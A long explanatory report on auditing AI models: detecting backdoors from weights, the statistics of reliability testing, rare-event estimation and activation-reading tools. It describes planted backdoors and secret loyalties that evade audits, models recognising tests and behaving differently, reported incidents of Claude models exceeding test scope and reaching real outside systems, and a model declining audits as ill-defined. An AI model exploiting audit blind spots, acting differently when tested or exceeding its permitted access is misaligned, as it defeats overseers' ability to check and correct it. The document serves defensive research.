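Researchers can train a language model to assess weights, so they don't have to choose statistics by hand. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) takes this approach. Each row of a small network's weight matrices is converted into a vector like those a language model normally receives for tokens, and labelled with the matrix it came from. The language model receives all the rows, followed by an English question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", and picks a short answer.

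The training set contained about 4,400 small networks. Many had harmless planted defects, such as dead neurons or added noise, but none had a backdoor. To assess a new network, the researchers ask the language model 13 questions, score each answer by how strongly the model prefers a suspicious reply, and average the scores.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On one standard kind of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93, and at one threshold the oracle caught 94% of backdoored networks while flagging 20% of clean ones. Across four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC fell to 0.81.

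The oracle was more consistent than the handmade statistics. Its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 across the separate kinds of backdoor, while that of the best handmade statistic ranged from 0.93 on the kind it suited to 0.45, worse than guessing, on another. Some backdoors were almost undetectable. One backdoored network scored −56.5, nearly the same as the −55.5 of a typical clean network. All the networks were tiny, with about 2,000 weights each, and the researchers expect the method to need too much compute beyond a few million weights unless the input can be compressed.

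### General-purpose models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model with no special training for this task, can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. They call this weight-space programming. Given 17,253 weights as text and no tools, Astra recognized, with 99% confidence, a network that plays the video game Breakout. It also named the shape that each of three small image generators draws.

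When Astra had only the weights, it failed the task closest to a safety audit, which was to say which of two language models had been fine-tuned to flatter its users. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude that summarises the MIT experiments, Astra was wrong in all four attempts. When it could write prompts and see which words the models attended to, it gave the right answer for all three pairs it was shown. Attention patterns are activations, so the successful version of the test required running the models.

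Maier (2026) objected in *Weight-Space Programming* that the MIT experiments vary in strength, since some cover thousands of trials and others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London then repeated several of the experiments in a three-day sprint. They report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both were using the weights, since they did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled.

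Most of the information came from the first layer. Each weight there belongs to a known square of the game board and a known type of object, and the prompt labels the types. Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python turn these weights into a heatmap on which a person can recognise most of the games. The Turing team also trained networks on three new games. For these, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand still to whack it. An auditor would need to know the rules, because they determine what the network does.

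The team then tested auditing directly by giving Astra the weights of two language models, with 190 million weights each, as plain text. They told Astra that one model was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. In other tests, Astra had to choose between two adapters for a larger model. Astra could not run any code.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
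|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are good evidence that Astra did better than guessing, and they come from very few networks. The ten runs in the first row all used the same poisoned model, and the 32 cases in the third come from four adapters. In the first test, the two models were also trained separately from the start, so there were many differences to notice. Astra pointed to a few rare tokens that only the poisoned model had learned anything about. It took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Astra never found the trigger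 or described the malicious behaviour in any test.

Astra did better than chance on adapters that always lie but no better than chance on backdoored ones, which ordinary testing is also likely to miss. This may be because an adapter that always lies changes the model's behaviour on every input, while a backdoored one changes it only when the trigger appears. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) reports a similar difference, with Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosing 16 of 18 flawed networks from their weights but finding only one of three hidden triggers.

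### Recognising patterns or tracing the computation

A reader that could follow a network's computation from input to output could predict what the network would do in new situations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) looked for signs of this ability in Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave the model all of the roughly 125,000 weights of several image classifiers as text, without tools. Some of the classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal.

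The model was good at arithmetic on individual layers. It detected that the final layer treated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six, which is the split between vehicles and animals in the usual class order. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model detected the split in its new place but still labelled the classes in the usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it labelled the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses.

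The model made a similar error with a classifier of satellite photographs that was 99.57% accurate, describing it with 70% confidence as a classifier of animal photographs. The model correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but labelled that output "frog" when it stood for trees. Ahmed concludes that the model combines correct local calculations with guesses based on famous datasets, and he found no evidence that it traces the computation through the middle layers. These results are limited evidence of what such models could do, because most tests were run only once, the model had no calculator, and Ahmed relied partly on the model's own account of which layers it had read.

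Kabra and colleagues met a related obstacle when they trained their oracle to work out the result of a block of several operations all at once. Its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99% on complete small networks once ordinary code carried the intermediate results from one step to the next. But an oracle that calculates a network's output for a concrete input is in effect running the network, so this success counts as dynamic assessment.

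Some networks can be fully understood by reading their weights. In one MIT experiment that the Turing team repeated, Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, without training, and used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. Claude Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra each translated this network into a short Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. But Astra had designed the network as a set of rules and then converted them into weights, so the two models had rules to recover. A trained network isn't converted from a set of rules, and it uses nearly all of its weights.

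Numerical analysis tools help with some weight-reading tasks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) lets language models analyse a network's weights with code but not run the network. On ten reading tasks, such as recognising what a small network was trained for, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. On another five tasks, the models had to judge whether a network lacks a skill or has it in a blocked form. Three Claude models did about as well as random guessing on these, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. This distinction matters to a safety assessor because a dangerous skill that is only blocked may come back.

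### What happens in larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those companies deploy, and the evidence on larger models is discouraging. Lelle tested a simple statistic that measures how much the size of an adapter's update varies from matrix to matrix. For a base model with 1.5 billion weights, it separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. For a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUROC was 0.65, and no similar statistic got above 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

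The second figure is imprecise, because the test at 7 billion weights included only four clean adapters. Richer statistics might also work better on larger models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a classifier that combines 20 numbers on 500 labelled adapters, but they tested no models above 3 billion weights. A change in adapter rank (the width of the thin matrices) can also make a scan fail. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

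The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Several teams competed to detect backdoors in image classifiers, language models and other networks, and the organisers kept the test models secret. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has reference models for comparison. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

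The competitors had more success with trigger inversion, especially on larger models. This method runs the model repeatedly to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation, and Reese and colleagues think neither approach has solved the detection of backdoors in today's large language models. They also found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers could exploit these as they would planted ones, so a scan that flags such a model has detected a real weakness.

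Some limits on detecting hidden behaviour will remain even with better statistics. Cryptographic theorems rule out guaranteed detection in some settings, and an informed adversary can defeat known scans, including Khilar's.

Scanning can still catch backdoors that testing misses. Lelle also built a detector that runs the model on a fixed set of opening phrases and looks for suspicious changes in its answers. It worked on the 7-billion-weight model without adjustment, but on the smaller model it missed 13–17% of the poisoned adapters when none of its phrases resembled the trigger. The weight statistic caught all of those.

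### How much a flag is worth

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many poisoned models as clean ones. Poisoned models are presumably much rarer in a public repository, so a larger share of the models flagged there would be clean. Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 models, of which one in 100 is poisoned, and the scan performs as well as the weight oracle did on its standard kind of backdoor, detecting 94% of poisoned models and wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones.

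- Of the 100 poisoned models, the scan flags 94.
- Of the 9,900 clean models, it flags 1,980.
- That makes 2,074 flagged models, of which 94, or about 4.5%, are poisoned.

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of poisoned and clean models, 82% of the flagged models would be poisoned. In general, this share is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the proportion of models that are poisoned. When p is small, the share depends mostly on the ratio of f to p.

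The scan would still be useful for deciding which models to test first. The 2,074 flagged models contain 94% of the poisoned ones, and only about one in 1,300 of the models it passes is poisoned. But an auditor who rejected every flagged model would throw out about 21 clean ones for each poisoned one.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95% for half of the flagged models to be poisoned. None of the experiments described here included enough clean models to establish a rate that low. The adapter classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters in each model family, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, even if it caught every poisoned adapter, only about one in seven flagged adapters would be poisoned.

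## How much running does a reliability claim need?

Fifty clean adapters were too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. For the same reason, test runs without a failure can establish a low failure rate only if there are many of them. This is a serious limit for safety because the worst failures are often so rare that a few thousand test prompts would probably not trigger one.

### Three divided by the number of runs

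Suppose a tester draws n inputs from the operational profile, runs the model once on each and sees no failures. Let p be the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the runs are independent, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the pfd is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.0003, a rate that would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

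| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the pfd | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true pfd may be far below the limit, or even zero. The 95% describes the test rather than the model. It means that software with a pfd above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. If one of the 10,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 0.00047. The developer can't fix the fault and then count only the passes, because the fix creates a different model.

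The poisonous gas example used a probability of failure on demand of one in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is nearly a third of the million requests that chatbot gets in a year.

### The aircraft problem

Engineers of life-critical software faced this limit long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have a failure probability of only 10^-9 on a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10^10 hours. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Even 114 years is optimistic, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate. By the 3/n rule, a demonstration with no failures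 would take 3 billion missions, or 3 × 10^10 hours.

The waiting time depends on how quickly testers can supply inputs. A flight controller processes about ten inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli assumed that a test takes as long as real operation. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement would take about 16 days.

Developers can also easily test language models faster than real time by running thousands of copies at once. But language models have far more users than a flight controller. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. The 3 billion clean runs needed for a limit of one in a billion are little more than a day of that traffic, so a large developer might manage the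 computation. Someone would still have to decide whether each reply was a failure. Butler and Finelli point out that for ordinary software, too, checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by asking what an assessor should believe. If the assessor starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To give it a 50% chance of running for another billion, the assessor would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

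An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from those prior reasons. To believe that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, the assessor must have more or less believed it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found little. If a development method has succeeded in all eight of its past projects, an assessor with no other information should give it a 90% chance of succeeding in the ninth, which is far too low. Proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

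Assessors of neural networks start with even less evidence, because the available proofs cover narrow sets of inputs and scans of the weights miss some backdoors.

### When the tests resemble one another

The 3/n rule holds only if the runs are independent, but failures often cluster. A tester who writes 100 requests and produces 100 rewordings of each has 10,000 prompts but only 100 separately chosen topics. If the model mishandles a topic, it may fail on many of the rewordings.

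Salako and Zhao describe clustering with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1)

If λ equals p, this is the old formula. When λ is larger and p is small, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − λ)). With λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so 10,000 tests without a failure provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.003. If λ = 1, the system fails either every test or none, so a system with a pfd of 0.001 would have a 99.9% chance of passing every test, no matter how many are run.

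An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with what the assessor believed before testing. If the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean record can be a sign that the tests are too easy or that the tester isn't noticing failures.

Systems simple enough to have no faults at all are an exception. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% sure is faultless. In that case, more clean tests never reduce the assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao don't extend the exception to self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it would be hard to defend for a chatbot. For such systems, a few isolated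 failures in a long test can justify more confidence than a perfect record, because they are evidence against failures occurring in clusters.

### Stress tests and the rate in use

A stress test uses harsher inputs than ordinary use, so it finds failures in far fewer runs. It can also support a claim about the reliability of a bridge, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events, and handling one hard combination doesn't guarantee that it will handle another that looks easier. They regard stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging.

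Consider a chatbot with both of the weaknesses described earlier: it wrongly answers 40% of dangerous requests written in a certain cipher and 0.1% of plain ones. A stress test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 20%. If only one dangerous request in 100,000 arrives in cipher, the rate in use is

0.00001 × 40% + 0.99999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.1%

The stress test overstates the failure rate in real use by a factor of 200. If the cipher's share of real use rises to 1%, that rate becomes about 0.5%, while the stress result stays the same. To convert one rate into the other, a tester needs the failure rate for each kind of input and that kind's share of real use. When a program finds a string that breaks the model by searching through millions of them, nobody knows how often users would type anything like that string.

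Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a recent example. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in general release. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This shows that the model can behave this way, which is reason enough to act. But the rate applies to one challenge under unusual conditions, and with so few runs, the true rate for that challenge could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

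### Reaching rare replies with fewer runs

Whether a chatbot fails depends partly on chance, both in which request arrives and in which reply the software picks. Most safety tests sample only one or a few replies per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this misses, using 313 plainly harmful requests and five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B picked its most likely token at every step, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

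Drawing that many replies is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it had made each one:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and the unsafe model. Suppose the unsafe model makes every harmful reply 1,000 times more likely. If 10 of its 100 replies are harmful, each harmful reply counts as 0.001, and the estimate for the original model is 0.01/100, or one in 10,000.

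The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 replies. Plain sampling is a weak check on estimates that low, because at a true probability of 10^-4, the 10,000 plain samples used for comparison contain one harmful reply on average, and none more than a third of the time.

Importance sampling can also go wrong without warning, because the estimate will usually leave out any kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the altered version to make the event more likely while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 10^-9. For one family of events with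 probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, after accounting for training.

The errors were still large. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. An estimate for a one-in-100-million event could therefore come out near one in 6 million. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion weights.

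Liu and colleagues use only the original model, not the unsafe version. Their method pauses the model partway through its replies, groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, and uses more of the remaining computation on the suspicious ones. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished replies are turning toxic. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five copies end up toxic and no other reply does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, though poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise.

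Other researchers study failures that depend on the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton set out to estimate how often a random input makes a given token a language model's top choice. Searching for such inputs gives no useful estimate if the search finds none. They therefore proposed fitting a statistical distribution to the model's activations and calculating how much of it lies in the region that produces the token, which can give an estimate even for a failure that nobody has seen.

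*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several methods for estimating the probabilities of rare events in transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities, between 10^-9 and 10^-5, came from running each model on about 4 billion random inputs.

- Methods that search for inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens.
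- Wu and Hilton's activation method never collapsed to zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.
- Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the failure region in stages, was closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

An overestimate wastes a safety assessor's effort, while an estimate of zero could lead to the release of a dangerous model. None of these results concerns a model of the size that companies deploy.

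### Forecasting from the worst requests

A developer who has tested only a thousand requests also needs to predict how bad the worst of a million will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, assuming that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

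For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Both are far above the 0.01% for the worst request in the test set.

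Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses were very large. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions rather than of any harmful reply. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

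The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six. They also rely on future requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests.

### What more runs cannot fix

That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose the test leaves out some kind of request, such as those in a language the testers don't speak, that makes up a share s of real requests. The model might fail on all of them, so the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly s + 3/n. If s is 1%, no number of clean runs can bring the limit below 1%.

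Small differences in wording can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. A million harmless replies to the original would give almost no evidence of how the model responds when people ask the same thing in other words.

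A test also needs a reliable judge of failure. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it never detects a certain kind, clean runs set no limit on how often that kind occurs. As with scans of the weights, false alarms far outnumber real cases when failures are rare. If one reply in a million is a failure, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Developers usually have to use another language model as the judge, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that the judge misses.

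Even a large search can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

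Applying the 3/n rule to the 481 million transcripts would give a very low but meaningless limit, because the transcripts came from tests, training and other internal records rather than a sample of ordinary use. The four incidents were also clustered, since all of them occurred in tests built by the same partner. The result also depends on how well the two-stage scan detects incidents.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Conventional software does this only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their emissions during laboratory tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In measurements since 2025, leading models have distinguished test conversations from real ones well above chance, though not perfectly, and the written reasoning of some models has included comments that a scenario looks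 staged.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But if it recognised 90% of tests and always behaved well in those, 10,000 clean runs would give only as much evidence as 1,000 unrecognised ones, and if it recognised every test, they would give none. The problem is probably worst for the most serious failures, because it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity to disable a company's monitoring, for example. Mistaking a real situation for a test can also do harm. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was connected to the real internet.

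### A review of one developer's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for safety when no failure rate is available. It claims that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for this claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an alignment assessment of the current models. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

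In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes.

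A review on these terms can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents. It includes no new runs of the models, so it cannot provide the missing failure rate. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument from limited capability avoids some of the statistical problem. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, no input will make it do so, and the assessor doesn't need a representative sample of requests. But the assessor still has to judge the model's capabilities correctly, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating its models' covert capabilities. The argument also has to be made again for each more capable model. Once it fails, the case for safety will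 have to rest on evidence about behaviour.

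## Does seeing inside the model help once it can be run?

An assessor who runs a model may also have its weights. The extra access can only help in principle, because the assessor can still do everything an outsider can. But it may add little, and studying the internals takes time that could go into more test runs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the value of having the weights depends on what the assessor is trying to find.

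### Separating weights from computation

The MIT experiments on weight-space programming mixed tests in which GPT-6 Astra only read weights with tests in which it could also run code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die within a month. Most of the networks took ten clinical facts, such as age, and ten laboratory values, which were unnamed so that medical knowledge would not help. The data contained at most one planted relationship between the laboratory values and death. When present, it was either a threshold, where the risk rose once one value passed 6, or an interaction, where the risk rose only when two values were both high.

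Astra had to explain what each network computed and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. The relationship counted as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network. Astra was tested in three conditions, with the weights and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights, and with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. Only the condition without tools was static, as defined here.

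| Task | Weights, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the relationship, 353 weights | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Recover the relationship, 1,217 weights | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recover the relationship, 3,457 weights | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Recover the relationship, 38,401 weights | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
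| Find a group with distorted predictions, 209 weights | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across all network sizes, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs on networks with a calculator and gave no false positives in 21 runs on networks without one. Astra used only predictions in 12 of the 39 runs and 6 of the 21, and these runs were as accurate as the rest.

Without tools, Astra could not do all the arithmetic for the larger networks. It worked out the network's slope at one typical patient and extended it in a straight line. This is a poor way to describe an interaction. The planted one added

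1.6 × σ(u) × σ(v)

to the log-odds of death, where u and v are the two laboratory values and σ climbs from near 0 to near 1 around a value of 5. At u = v = 5, the slope in each direction is 0.4. A straight-line formula would therefore add 0.4 for every unit of u, whatever v is. But when v is 2, σ(v) is about 0.002, and raising u has almost no effect.

The last row of the table is closest to a safety audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. This could happen if families took dying patients home. Given a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined most audits and repairs as impossible to define, so the row shows results with a longer instruction that told it to choose a reasonable definition and continue. With a calculator, Astra found the group every time. In six runs on an unbiased network, it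 raised one false alarm, in a run where it had the weights.

A short script with access only to the model's predictions found nearly the same group in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the script's search knowing what kind of group they had planted, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

Results were worst for changing the network, the only task that required the weights. The goal was to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing other patients' log-odds. Astra with a calculator raised the group's by about 1.5 but shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script came slightly closer to the target and shifted other patients' log-odds slightly less.

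In the similar study by Nusrat and Nusrat, an auditor who saw only a network's outputs did worse than one who read the weights, but the outputs-only auditor had no calculator and a limited number of queries. Liu and Yang conclude that how well an audit goes depends on the budget for computation and queries, not on whether the auditor can see the weights.

### Why a rare trigger is different

That conclusion applies to these networks because queries could cover their inputs. The laboratory values were spread evenly from 0 to 10, so 40% of simulated patients had values above the threshold of 6. Even women farmers would appear about 40 times in 1,000 patients. The planted effects also grew gradually, so an auditor whose query came close to one would see part of the effect and could search nearby.

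A language model with an unknown trigger offers neither advantage. Even a two-token trigger is one of billions of possible phrases, so a million random tries would almost certainly miss it. A near miss may also produce normal behaviour, especially if whoever installed the trigger trained the model on near misses.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage political violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. They also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations that involved a different politician or lacked the extreme views. The 7-billion-weight model showed the harmful behaviour in 69.5% of conversations that met both conditions and in 1.5% of those that involved that politician but lacked the extreme views. When the training data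 left out the refusals, the rate in conversations without the extreme views was 22%, which would have given an auditor far more harmful responses to notice.

Auditors tested the models with five prompting techniques, taking 30 replies for each combination of model and technique. They detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user set it off but not which politician it served. Once they had the politician's name, the detection rate on the three main models ranged from 0 to 17%, depending on the technique.

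These results show how little output testing can reveal, but they don't show that internal access would have worked, because Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods on the models. Inspecting the training data did help. A language model rated samples of the data by how concerning they were, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up a small share, though less precisely as that share fell.

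### What the activation readers compute

A linear probe is the simplest way to interpret activations recorded during a run. It computes a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one place in the network, w is a list of fitted numbers of the same length, and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, activations of (3, 1) score 5 and activations of (1, 3) score −1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled runs, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that one kind scores high and the other low. The probe is cheap enough to apply to every token, but it looks only for the property in its training labels.

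A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates the activations as a sum of learned directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given token. Researchers, or another language model, then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts on which it is strong. One might respond to discussions of government regulation, for instance. A concept that rarely appears in the autoencoder's training text may get no direction of its own.

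Other methods describe activations in sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They gave the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and added the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder positions. They trained it on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify text and predict neighbouring words.

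The oracle could then recover some facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in the prompt. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. It matched or beat the best black-box method in two of three such tests of secret-keeping.

An oracle's answers are hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when its confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the wording of an answer doesn't show how certain it is. An oracle can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in the activations and information that the oracle can put into words, so an answer that doesn't mention a concept doesn't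 prove that the concept is absent.

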